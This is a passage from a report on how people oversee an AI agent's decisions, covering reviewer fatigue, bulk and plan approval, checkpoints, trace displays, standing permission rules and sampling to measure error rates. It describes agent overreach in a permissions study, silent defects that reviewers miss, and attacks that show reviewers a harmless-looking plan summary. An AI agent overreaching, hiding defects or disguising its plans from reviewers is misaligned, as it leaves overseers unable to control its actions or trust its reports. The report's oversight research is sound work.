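The radiologists became stricter about what they would flag, without becoming worse at telling cancers from healthy cases. If the retailer's reviewers raised their threshold by the same 0.12, their catch rate would fall from 70% to 66% and their false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.7%.

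All of the catch rates in the table are too high because the study left out cancers that both radiologists missed. Backmann and colleagues also estimated that faster reading explained only 17% of the fall in detected cancers, so making people slow down might not reverse much of it.

In England, two readers examine every mammogram, normally in the same order, so if their attention fades, it fades on the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, set out a trial that aimed to catch more cancers by having the second reader work through half of the batches backwards, so that the two readers would be freshest for different women.

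*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) found that having two readers go through a batch in opposite orders made no difference to cancer detection. Among 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, the readers found cancer in 0.88% of those whose batches they read in opposite orders and 0.87% of the others. Opposite orders should also have made the readers disagree more often if their attention peaked at different points, but they did not. The most likely reason is that readers' attention declined little within a batch. The median batch held only 35 cases, and a reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the fortieth case as at the first. The share of women called back for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over those 40 cases.

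Many of the readers went through several batches without a break, so a later analysis, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), could cover much longer runs. The call-back rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a run to 3.24% at the two-hundredth case, with no significant fall in cancers detected. This analysis also counted cancers that came to light within three years of screening, so it could include some that both readers had missed. The call-back rate fell whether readers went through a list forwards or backwards, so the fall can't be explained by higher-risk women being at the top of the list.

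Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that performance improves over a long run and recommend letting readers do up to 200 cases at a stretch. They contrast this with the Norwegian result, in which the rate of detected cancers fell by 10% between positions 10 and 200. In their English data, the odds of detecting a cancer fell by an estimated 0.2% for every five further cases, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 0.08%. Over 200 cases that compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of 21% to a rise of 3%. The English data are therefore compatible with no decline and also with one as large as Norway's.

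Both groups of researchers think a rising decision threshold could explain what they saw. A higher threshold is arguably an improvement in screening, where each false alarm frightens a healthy woman, but it would cost the retailer money because its misses are far more expensive than its false alarms.

Laboratory sessions can produce a much steeper decline. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six earlier experiments. Readers sped up by 9% to 23% where times were available. The catch rate fell by 41 percentage points over 100 CT scans and by eight over 100 chest X-rays. It did not fall significantly in sessions of 27 or 50 mammograms, and it rose by 15 points in the shortest sessions. The CT result may owe a lot to the experiment's design, because the images scrolled at a fixed speed, whereas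 radiologists set their own pace in clinical practice. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance declined over time at a high workload but not at low or medium ones.

### The previous answer

The batch-length studies are about slow drift, but a reviewer's answer can also depend on the item just before it. In a contrast effect, a poor item makes the next one look better. In assimilation, the next score moves towards the last one. In the gambler's fallacy, people expect even a short run of answers to contain the usual mix, so after one "yes" they lean towards "no".

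Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found that online workers who labelled text shifted their judgements away from the previous one in one task and towards it in another. In the first task, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. Among workers who did not give the same answer throughout, the odds of a "true" answer were about a sixth lower straight after another "true". In the second, workers rated translations on a 100-point scale. The same worker gave a higher score after a good translation than after a bad one, by 0.18 standard deviations on average. Among careful workers this effect weakened over a session of 100 sentences, presumably because they had worked out how to use the scale.

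Mathur and colleagues cite Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), who found evidence of the gambler's fallacy in the decisions of three groups of professionals: asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. The loan officers are the most like refund reviewers, since they also approve or refuse an application from a file.

In a low-error class, the fallacy would matter mainly after an error, because reviewers expect long runs of correct decisions. Software mistakes often come in clusters, for example when a courier's tracking feed fails and the agent refunds a hundred parcels that arrived. A reviewer who has just flagged two of these refunds in a row may feel that a third is unlikely and let it through, even though grouping them should make the pattern obvious.

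It is still unclear whether grouping similar decisions strengthens sequence effects. Mathur and colleagues found no reliable effect among careful workers who rated headlines for several emotions, and suggest this may be because six other ratings came between one rating of anger and the next. If so, a mixed queue offers some protection that sorting would remove. Their dataset was also small, so they may have missed an effect. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) mentions a case which also suggests that grouping may matter. After several highly subjective texts in a row, one annotator felt more alert to objectivity and may have scored the next texts lower as a result.

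Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a different random order, so that the distortions cancel out when several people's scores are averaged. That works for building a dataset, but it doesn't help a customer whose refund depends on one reviewer.

### From images to refunds

There seems to be no published experiment in which people reviewed the same refunds, claims or posts both grouped and ungrouped. Similar studies of content moderation show that such a test would be easy to run. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat judged posts in batches of 20, but the posts were in random order and the experiment tested whether explanations made moderators faster. In *HateBuffer* (2025), people moderated 100 comments in about 18 minutes so that researchers could test whether softening the text affected accuracy.

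Perceptual adaptation is the mechanism least likely to carry over to refund reviews, since it depends on how images look, and a refund reviewer compares dates, amounts and short messages. Reviewers might instead gain familiarity with one policy and one set of records. This is plausible and consistent with the faster readings after the first few mammograms, but radiologists in those studies never had to switch between policies.

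The disadvantages should carry over more easily. The threshold rises because of what people expect to find, which depends little on whether they are looking at an image, and the evidence for sequence effects already comes from text and case files. A hurried refund reviewer can also save far more time than a radiologist by skipping evidence, because the whole mammogram is already on the screen but the delivery record has to be opened. The evidence therefore supports modest grouping mainly as a way to save time, and grouping may not raise the catch rate.

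### Choosing what to group and for how long

The retailer should group decisions so that errors within a group would look alike and be found in the same place. For refunds, that means grouping by reason and perhaps by courier. The amount is less useful, since a $20 refund for a lost parcel and a $20 refund for a duplicate charge go wrong in different ways. The software should randomize the order within each group. If it put the most suspicious refunds first, reviewers would end every batch on items that were nearly all correct, and the logs would show the same illusory decline as in Norway.

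The published suggestions for batch length vary widely.

| Source | Items | Suggested batch | Time per item | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backmann and colleagues | Mammograms | 60–70 | 20–30 seconds | 20–35 minutes |
| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016 | Mammograms | Up to 60 | 30–45 seconds | Up to 45 minutes |
| Jones and colleagues | Breast MRI scans | 50 | 56–78 seconds | 47–65 minutes |
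| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2024 | Mammograms | Up to 200 | 36 seconds | Up to 2 hours |

None of these figures is a sharp limit. The Norwegian model assumes a steady decline, so it can't reveal a point at which things get worse, and the suggestion of 60–70 rests partly on other research into fatigue. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reported the English trial's suggestion of 60, which reflects how far the trial's data went. The MRI figure comes from *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* (Jones, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), in which 43 readers worked through 125 scans and learned the right answer after each. Their accuracy tended to fall after about 50 scans in a batch. They chose their own batch lengths, though the 15 who read all 125 in one go showed a similar pattern.

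It is also unclear whether to translate these figures by number of items or by time. The number of items matters if long batches do harm by teaching people that errors are rare, whereas time matters if the cause is fatigue. For refunds that take two minutes each, a time limit is stricter, because a reviewer gets through only 30 in an hour and a batch of 150 would take five hours. For comments that take 11 seconds each, a limit on the number of items is stricter, because a moderator gets through more than 300 in an hour. A sensible starting point for the retailer is a batch of 15 to 30 refunds, which takes between 30 minutes and an hour. For quick items such as comments, it would be safer to stop at 60 or so, even though that takes only 11 minutes.

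A batch should end early if something interrupts the reviewer for more than a few minutes, or if the reviewer wants to stop. It should also end when several errors of the same kind turn up, because finding out what has gone wrong with the agent is then more useful than continuing the batch. The reviewer should be able to go back to earlier refunds in the batch, since the first case of a new pattern is easy to miss until the second appears.

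Breaks affect a reviewer's threshold for flagging a case as well as their fatigue. In the English data, readers were most willing to call women back at the start of a working day, when they called back about 5%. The figure was 4.7% at the start of a run when runs that followed shorter breaks were also counted, so a short break undid only part of the drift. If other kinds of review follow the same pattern, it makes sense to schedule account closures, where a miss costs $2,000, at the start of the shift and small refunds at the end.

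### Signs that a batch is too long

With random order inside each group, a refund at position 25 is as likely to be wrong as one at position 5, so any difference in how reviewers treat them must come from the reviewers. Across many batches, the retailer should compare early and late positions on time per item, records opened, share flagged, and correct flags per hundred items.

A batch is too long when reviewers find fewer confirmed errors per hundred items later in the batch. A drop in the number of records they open is an earlier warning. Shorter review times alone are not a concern, and neither is a drop in flags if the missing flags would have been false alarms.

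Confirmed errors are scarce. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 66% between the first and second halves of a batch, by the usual statistical standards, the retailer's reviewers would need to see about 4,000 wrong decisions. They see about six a day, so this would take nearly two years. Planted errors can shorten the wait. Until there are enough of them, only records opened and time per item will show a change within weeks.

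Mathur and colleagues' test for sequence effects also works on review logs. It predicts each answer from the right answer and the previous one:

answer = β₀ + β₁ × previous answer + β₂ × right answer

If reviewers judge each item on its merits, β₁ is zero. A negative value means they tend to decide the opposite way from last time, and a positive value means they tend to repeat their last decision. For yes-or-no answers, the same terms go into a logistic regression. The right answers have to come from a second, careful review, because otherwise a real run of errors would look like a reviewer repeating a decision. The test also takes a long time, because with about 13 flags among 890 decisions a day, two would fall in a row by chance only about once a week.

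## Settling many actions with one decision

A reviewer who works through thirty refunds in a row still gives thirty answers. The retailer could cover far more of its 20,000 daily decisions if one answer settled many of them, and there are three common ways to do this. Bulk approval settles a group of actions already waiting, such as 200 refunds for lost parcels. In plan approval, an agent lists the steps it intends to take, such as those for merging a customer's two accounts, and carries them all out once a person agrees. A standing rule covers actions that haven't come up yet. For example, the retailer might allow every refund under $20, have the agent ask about larger ones, and forbid it to close any account that holds store credit.

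### Fewer decisions, larger mistakes

People who make fewer decisions can spend longer on each one. A reviewer could reasonably spend twenty minutes on a decision that settles 200 refunds of $20 each, though that would be far too long for a single refund.

The drawback of bulk approval is that mistakes arrive all at once. Suppose a reviewer is wrong 1% of the time. Over 200 separate refunds, the reviewer makes two mistakes on average and rarely more than six. If one answer covers all 200, the average is still two, but there is a 1% chance that all 200 are wrong and otherwise none are. Bulk approval lowers the expected number of mistakes only if the reviewer is right more often about the group than about single items.

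That is plausible when every item shares the same mistake. If the agent has applied last year's returns policy to the whole group, any one refund will reveal it. A single wrong item among correct ones is much harder to find. At the error rate for small refunds, 0.5%, a group of 200 contains one wrong refund on average. A reviewer who opens ten at random and then approves the group has a 5% chance of seeing it and, at a catch rate of 0.7, a 3.5% chance of stopping it. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the reviewer would have to open 190. If the agent had wrongly issued half of the refunds, a random ten would include at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time.

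### Denials signed fifty at a time

Cigna's doctors allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denied claim, using a system that let them deny claims in bulk. The newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described the system in 2023 from internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna calls it PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former directors said they signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said.

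An internal Cigna scorecard credited one director with 121,000 cases in the first two months of 2022, another with more than 80,000 and a third with more than 63,000. Those three would account for most of the 300,000 denials. At the average of 1.2 seconds each, 121,000 denials take about 40 hours, or roughly an hour per working day. The former director's figure of 50 in 10 seconds is six times that rate, so it may describe the quickest stretches. The claim that the scorecard counted denials also comes from former Cigna doctors. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the scorecard.

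Matching codes can give the right answer for most patients but the wrong one for a patient whose circumstances the codes don't capture. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, or 15,000 of the 300,000 refusals, so the company could learn little from appeals about errors among the other 285,000.

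Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a process that speeds up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna said that the process covers about 50 procedures and that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. The review happens after treatment, so it doesn't prevent anyone from receiving care, and doctors can appeal or resubmit a claim with a new diagnosis code. Cigna also maintained that medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, the software checked about 5 million claims in two months, which is believable for an insurer with 18 million members. But the 94% figure isn't evidence that the denials were correct, and the dispute is about how carefully anyone checked them.

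Cigna argued in court that a medical director makes the decision, as its insurance plans require, because a director controls the software. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected this reading, finding that an algorithm's decision does not become a director's just because the director "pushes the button". He also found that three plaintiffs lacked standing, because Cigna had evidence that their claims never went through PxDx. The case is still undecided. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed a schedule for arguing until March 2027 over whether it can proceed as a class action.

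### Approving a plan before it runs

Users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a single command, according to Anthropic. It is tempting to conclude that people are thirteen times better at finding mistakes in plans. But a rejection rate depends on how much there is to reject as well as on the reviewer:

rejection rate = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

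Users with the retailer's catch rate of 0.7 and false-alarm rate of 1% would reject 3% of commands if 2.9% were wrong. Paying the same attention, they would reject 39% of plans if 55% were wrong. That error rate is plausible because a plan is the agent's first guess at what somebody wants. Users may also reject a sound plan because reading it changed their minds. Anthropic published no check of whether the rejected plans were faulty or the approved ones sound, so the 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not how often they catch faulty ones.

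There is still a good argument for reviewing plans. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. An agent that changes the bank details on an account and then refunds a large order takes two routine steps that may together be theft. A reviewer who sees them an hour apart could approve both, but a plan would show them together.

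A plan also leaves out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument, meaning a value that the agent passes to a command. For example, a user might approve the plan "Refund the customer for the lost parcel", and the agent might then refund $2,000 instead of $20. Plan approval works better when the plan specifies the values that matter and the software stops the agent if it departs from them.

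*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers oversee agents by combining planning with limits set beforehand, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards. They drafted plans with the agent partly to make the later checks easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to approving every action. It also relays a warning from Google DeepMind about attacks that show reviewers a harmless-looking summary. These attacks are a particular danger for plans and bulk approvals, because the reviewer often judges only the summary.

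### Where to put the checkpoints

A person can also approve a plan and then check the work at a few points. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) modelled where to place those checks. They first watched eight people use commercial agents and saw a recurring pattern. The user checks whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, the user goes back through the steps to find the first error, tells the agent how to correct it, and waits while the agent redoes everything from there.

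Each stage takes time. Let c be the time to confirm a result, d the time to inspect one step, a the time to explain a correction, and r the time the agent needs to redo one step. If the user has verified everything up to step i and next checks at step j, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)d + a + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step k. If each step succeeds with probability p, then P(no error) is p^(j−i) and P(first error at m) is p^(m−i−1) × (1 − p). The algorithm starts at the last step, where a check is required, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each position. The probabilities and times can differ from step to step.

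As a simplified example of the tradeoff, suppose an agent carries out ten steps. Each confirmation takes 15 seconds, inspecting a step takes 10 seconds, and redoing one takes 20 seconds. The table leaves out the time to explain a correction and assumes that a repaired series of steps is correct when the user checks it again.

| Expected time for checks and repairs | Each step 95% reliable | Each step 99% reliable |
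|---|---|---|
| Check only at the end | 89 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Check after steps 5 and 10 | 78 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Check after every step | 173 seconds | 155 seconds |

A checkpoint halfway through saves time with the less reliable agent but adds time with the more reliable one. Checking every step is slowest with either agent.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model's checkpoints with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the intermediate checkpoints and 265 seconds with one check at the end, a saving of 13.54%. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks with an early error, which the checkpoints shortened by about 29%. They shortened tasks by about 2% when the error came in the middle and lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints.

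The experiment measured time, so it isn't evidence that checkpoints raise the catch rate. The model assumes that a user who checks a wrong result always notices the error, but people failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials in the preliminary study. In the main experiment, six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, whereas a reviewer who meets one error a week would probably confirm faster and miss more. Minimising time is also the wrong goal when a step can't be redone. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is, and the retailer should put one before any account closure.

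### What people see when they check

At a checkpoint, the user reads a trace, a record of the agent's steps that often includes summaries and screenshots. Long traces discourage people from reading them. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces from a web-browsing agent, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants worked with the agent's ordinary trace and missed many wrong results. Ten of twelve completed attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed.

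The second study tried three shorter displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays came with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. Still, several participants explained that they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, which is what a summary of a plan shows best.

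For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace. Participants who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that this gain came from two fewer false alarms, since participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The sample was too small for any of these differences to be precise, but a faster review that makes people more confident in their mistakes is a poor basis for approving a larger group of actions.

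*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar overconfidence in a larger experiment, in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. They were often highly confident while missing the silent defects, because they ran generic checks or misread evidence that something was wrong. Better navigation may help more with errors that the software has already flagged than with silent defects, which have no marker to open. In one case described in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a user of an interactive trace display opened each marked error in a long run and established that none had affected the rest of the work.

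How often people review actions may therefore matter less than which actions reach them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of methods for overseeing agents that operate a computer. In that comparison, the method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on their ability to correct them.

### Standing rules

Rules set in advance seem to avoid the problem of flagging attention, since a rule applies the same way every time. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, Yan's term for actions that go beyond what the user asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve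 or reject each action. Another set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. In a third group, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval.

The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) than the group that reviewed each action individually.

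| | Approve each action | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 35 |
| Overreach actions | 238 | 245 |
| Approved by the participant when asked | 96 | 133 |
| Refused by the participant when asked | 142 | 66 |
| Ran under an "allow" rule | – | 15 |
| Blocked by a "never" rule | – | 31 |
| Share that took effect | 40% | 60% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and then they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for the private-information category, where that rule would have blocked only overreach. They couldn't know that in advance, and "never" rules in the other categories blocked 11 actions that the task required.

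It isn't clear why people approved more overreach after writing rules. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so the prompts went to more permissive people, but this can't explain why the total amount of overreach that took effect also rose. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel protected. Overreach also isn't the same as error, since some participants may have been glad to get the lounge pass. Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group, though the gap was slightly wider, at 25 points, in the original random sample. The actions in the study had no real consequences.

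Few participants wrote a standing rule that settled anything, so the result is more a warning about "ask" than about standing rules. The "allow" and "never" rules together blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered (67%), a slightly higher share than people blocked when asked every time. The participants who wrote these rules had chosen to commit themselves, so the figure may not hold for others.

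Developers, who see far more prompts, tend to make the opposite mistake. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a programming-language interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic disregards such rules in the new automatic mode.

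A standing rule also depends on the software that decides which actions it covers. Yan built a classifier for this and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The experiment with people used fixed categories instead, so a live system could do worse than the table suggests.

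### One mistaken image, removed everywhere

Meta's image-matching banks apply one reviewer's judgement to many posts. When reviewers decide that a picture breaks the rules, Meta stores a digital fingerprint of it, and software removes matching pictures across the platform. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, describes a mistaken entry in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). The cartoon resembled the crest of Colombia's national police and showed officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer had wrongly added it to a bank for criminal organisations, and in January 2022 the software removed a copy that a user had posted 16 months earlier.

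Because the items were all copies of the same picture, one mistaken decision was wrong for every copy. Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered this bank. If each reviewer wrongly added one image in 20, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly add the same image only once in 400. But two people who apply the same guidelines to the same ambiguous cartoon are likely to make the same mistake. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different policy, which was also a mistake.

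Other users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon, and 210 of the appeals (98%) succeeded. Each successful appeal corrected one removal but left the image in the bank. The appeals and removals also triggered an automatic alert to an engineering team, but a month later the image was still in the bank. Meta took it out only after the Board took up the case. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals, so outsiders can't tell how many users didn't appeal.

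In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed in part to improve the process. It expected more of its teams to adopt a "circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals, and said that some established banks already flagged heavily appealed items within 48 hours. A breaker set at five successes in ten appeals would almost certainly have stopped the removals by the sixth or seventh appeal. Meta declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that figures for one part of its moderation system could confuse people. This objection has some merit, because a later stage can correct an earlier mistake, but in this case the later stage corrected 210 mistakes without fixing their cause.

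### Forming a group safely

The items in a group should be identical in everything the decision depends on. For the retailer's lost-parcel refunds, that means the same policy, the same version of the agent, no delivery scan, an amount below a fixed limit and no other claim from that customer in the past year. Names and order numbers can differ. A similar description or a high similarity score isn't enough, since an item that needs a different decision may differ only in its delivery record.

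The possible loss from a wrong decision should limit the size of the group. If all 200 refunds in a group are wrong, at about $30 each, the retailer loses about $6,000. Wrongly closing a day's 200 accounts could cost $400,000, so a reviewer should decide those closures one at a time.

The reviewer should see the number of items, their total value, the largest amount and the condition an item must meet to be in the group. The screen should also list what the agent assumed and what it looked for but couldn't find, and link to the original records as well as the agent's summary. A few refunds that the software picks at random can then reveal a shared mistake. Before anyone saves a standing rule, the software should run it against last month's actions and show what it would have allowed, blocked or sent back as a question.

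The system should remove exceptions from a group before the reviewer sees it. Suppose one of 200 refunds is wrong, and simple checks, such as for a delivery scan near the customer's address or an unusually high amount, pull out 12 refunds that include the wrong one 60% of the time. Reviewing those 12 separately takes 24 minutes and, at a catch rate of 0.7, stops the wrong refund 42% of the time. Reviewing 12 chosen at random would take as long and stop it about 4% of the time. Items with missing data should also count as exceptions. If the reviewer rejects the group, its items should go to individual review, because refusing them all automatically can be as wrong as refunding them all.

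Finally, the retailer must be able to reverse the whole group. For every action, it should record the identifier of the decision that allowed it and the state of the account beforehand. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs, moving deleted items to a recycle bin, and carrying out actions in stages. The retailer could issue the first 20 refunds and check that they went through as intended before releasing the other 180. After a few confirmed mistakes in the same group, it should pause the rule and reopen every decision made under it, including those of customers who never complained.

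## How much of a low-error class to review

Even after the retailer has grouped its small refunds, nobody opens most of them, but the retailer still needs to know how many are wrong. A common solution is to review a fixed share of the class, chosen at random. A small sample can show how common errors are but can't catch most of them, although managers tend to expect it to do both.

If the retailer reviews 1% of Class A, or 180 refunds a day, the work takes one reviewer's whole working day at two minutes each. The 180 refunds contain 0.9 errors on average. With a catch rate of 0.7, the reviewer catches an average of 0.63 errors a day, out of 90 in the class. At $30 an error, this saves $19 a day. To catch half of the errors, the retailer would have to review 71% of the class, which would take 71 reviewers.

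The same sample is worth much more for measuring the error rate. If a faulty update raised the rate from 0.5% to 3%, the agent would make 540 errors a day instead of 90 and lose the retailer another $13,500 a day. Detecting the increase a week sooner would save many times what the reviewer costs.

A retailer that wants to catch errors should review the decisions most likely to be wrong, as the next section explains. To measure the error rate, it has to give every decision in the class the same chance of selection. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report by the US public health agency CDC, draws this distinction for laboratories that examine cervical smears. Rechecking suspicious cases helps to find problem staff or practices, but only a random recheck can measure the laboratory's error rate.

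### When a sample turns up no errors

To find an error in a randomly chosen item, the reviewer must both draw a wrong item and notice that it is wrong. The probability of this is p × h, the error rate times the catch rate. The probability of finding nothing in n items is (1 − p × h)^n, so

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p × h)^n

For 180 small refunds, this comes to 47%. On most days, then, the reviewer will find nothing, although 90 refunds are wrong.

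The formula also shows how much reassurance a clean sample offers. We look for the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − p × h)^n = 0.05. When p × h is small, the left side is close to e^(−n × p × h), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper 95% bound is therefore

p ≈ 3/(n × h)

If reviewers catch everything, this becomes 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the rule first appeared in medicine in 1975 and that drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial.

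The table shows how many items reviewers must check without finding an error before the retailer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given level.

| Error rate to rule out | Catch rate 100% | Catch rate 70% | Catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 86 | 441 |
| 3% | 100 | 143 | 735 |
| 1% | 300 | 429 | 2,206 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 857 | 4,412 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,286 | 22,059 |

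Finding no errors in a day's 180 refunds rules out only error rates above 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate. The last column uses the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. At that catch rate, the same result would rule out only error rates above 12%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper bound as an estimate of the error rate in later calculations, to be conservative, can backfire. They recommend combining the new sample with what is already known. Suppose reviewers who miss nothing found 5 errors in the previous 1,000 refunds they reviewed and none in today's 180. If the agent hasn't changed, 5 errors in 1,180 is a reasonable estimate, which implies about 76 errors a day. A manager who planned for the upper bound of 1.7% would expect 300 and might take reviewers away from account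 closures. After a major update to the agent, the earlier refunds are much weaker evidence, and the bound from new refunds alone becomes more useful.

### Why a percentage is the wrong unit

None of these formulas include the size of the class. Two percent of 500 decisions is 10 items. If all 10 are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 26%, even with perfect reviewers. (The rule of three gives 30%, because it is less accurate for very small samples.) Two percent of 500,000 decisions is 10,000 items, which take 333 hours to review at two minutes each. If the reviewers find no errors, a sample of that size rules out any error rate above 0.03%.

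According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, manufacturers once commonly inspected a fixed 5%, 10% or 20% of each delivery, mistakenly believing that this gave constant protection. The textbook works through examples in which 4% of the items delivered are defective, and the buyer inspects a 10% sample and accepts the delivery only if the sample contains no defects.

| Items delivered | Items inspected | Chance that the buyer accepts the delivery |
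|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 81% |
| 100 | 10 | 65% |
| 200 | 20 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.35% |

If a buyer inspects a fixed percentage of each delivery, poor goods are more likely to pass in small deliveries because the samples are smaller. With a fixed sample size, the size of the delivery hardly matters. If 5% of the items are defective, a sample of 20 contains no defects 35.5% of the time when drawn from a delivery of 1,000 and 35.8% of the time when drawn from an endless supply. The size of the class matters only when the sample is a large part of it, as it would be for the retailer's 200 account closures.

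When reviewers do find errors, the number of items needed for a margin of error m, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p)/m²

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed claims for veterans' benefits, sets its sample this way. According to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Government Accountability Office's testimony to Congress, the Board wants to estimate its monthly accuracy rate to within five percentage points. It assumes about 90% accuracy for appeals under its older procedure and 87.5% under its newer one. It reviews about 137 and 164 cases a month respectively, compared with the 138 and 168 that the formula gives.

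A margin of five percentage points would be useless for small refunds, where the error rate is 0.5%. The margin should instead be a proportion of the error rate, and its size depends almost entirely on how many errors the reviewers find. After they find k errors, it is about ±196%/√k. The retailer needs to find 96 errors to know the rate to within a fifth of its value, which takes five months at 0.63 errors a day.

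### How soon a 1% sample reveals a change

Noticing a large change takes much less time than measuring the rate precisely. Suppose the error rate in Class A rises from 0.5% to 3%, and a second person confirms every error the reviewer reports, so that false alarms don't count. Over two days, the reviewer will find an average of 1.3 errors at the old rate and 7.6 at the new one. If the retailer investigates whenever the reviewer finds four or more in two days, it will notice the rise 94% of the time. By then, the agent will have made about 900 additional errors, at a cost of $27,000.

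This rule also triggers an investigation in about 4% of two-day periods when nothing has changed, or roughly once every seven weeks. If that is too often, the retailer can wait three days and investigate if it has found at least seven errors. It will then notice the rise 93% of the time and investigate needlessly less than once every two years. Waiting the third day costs another $13,500 if the rise is real.

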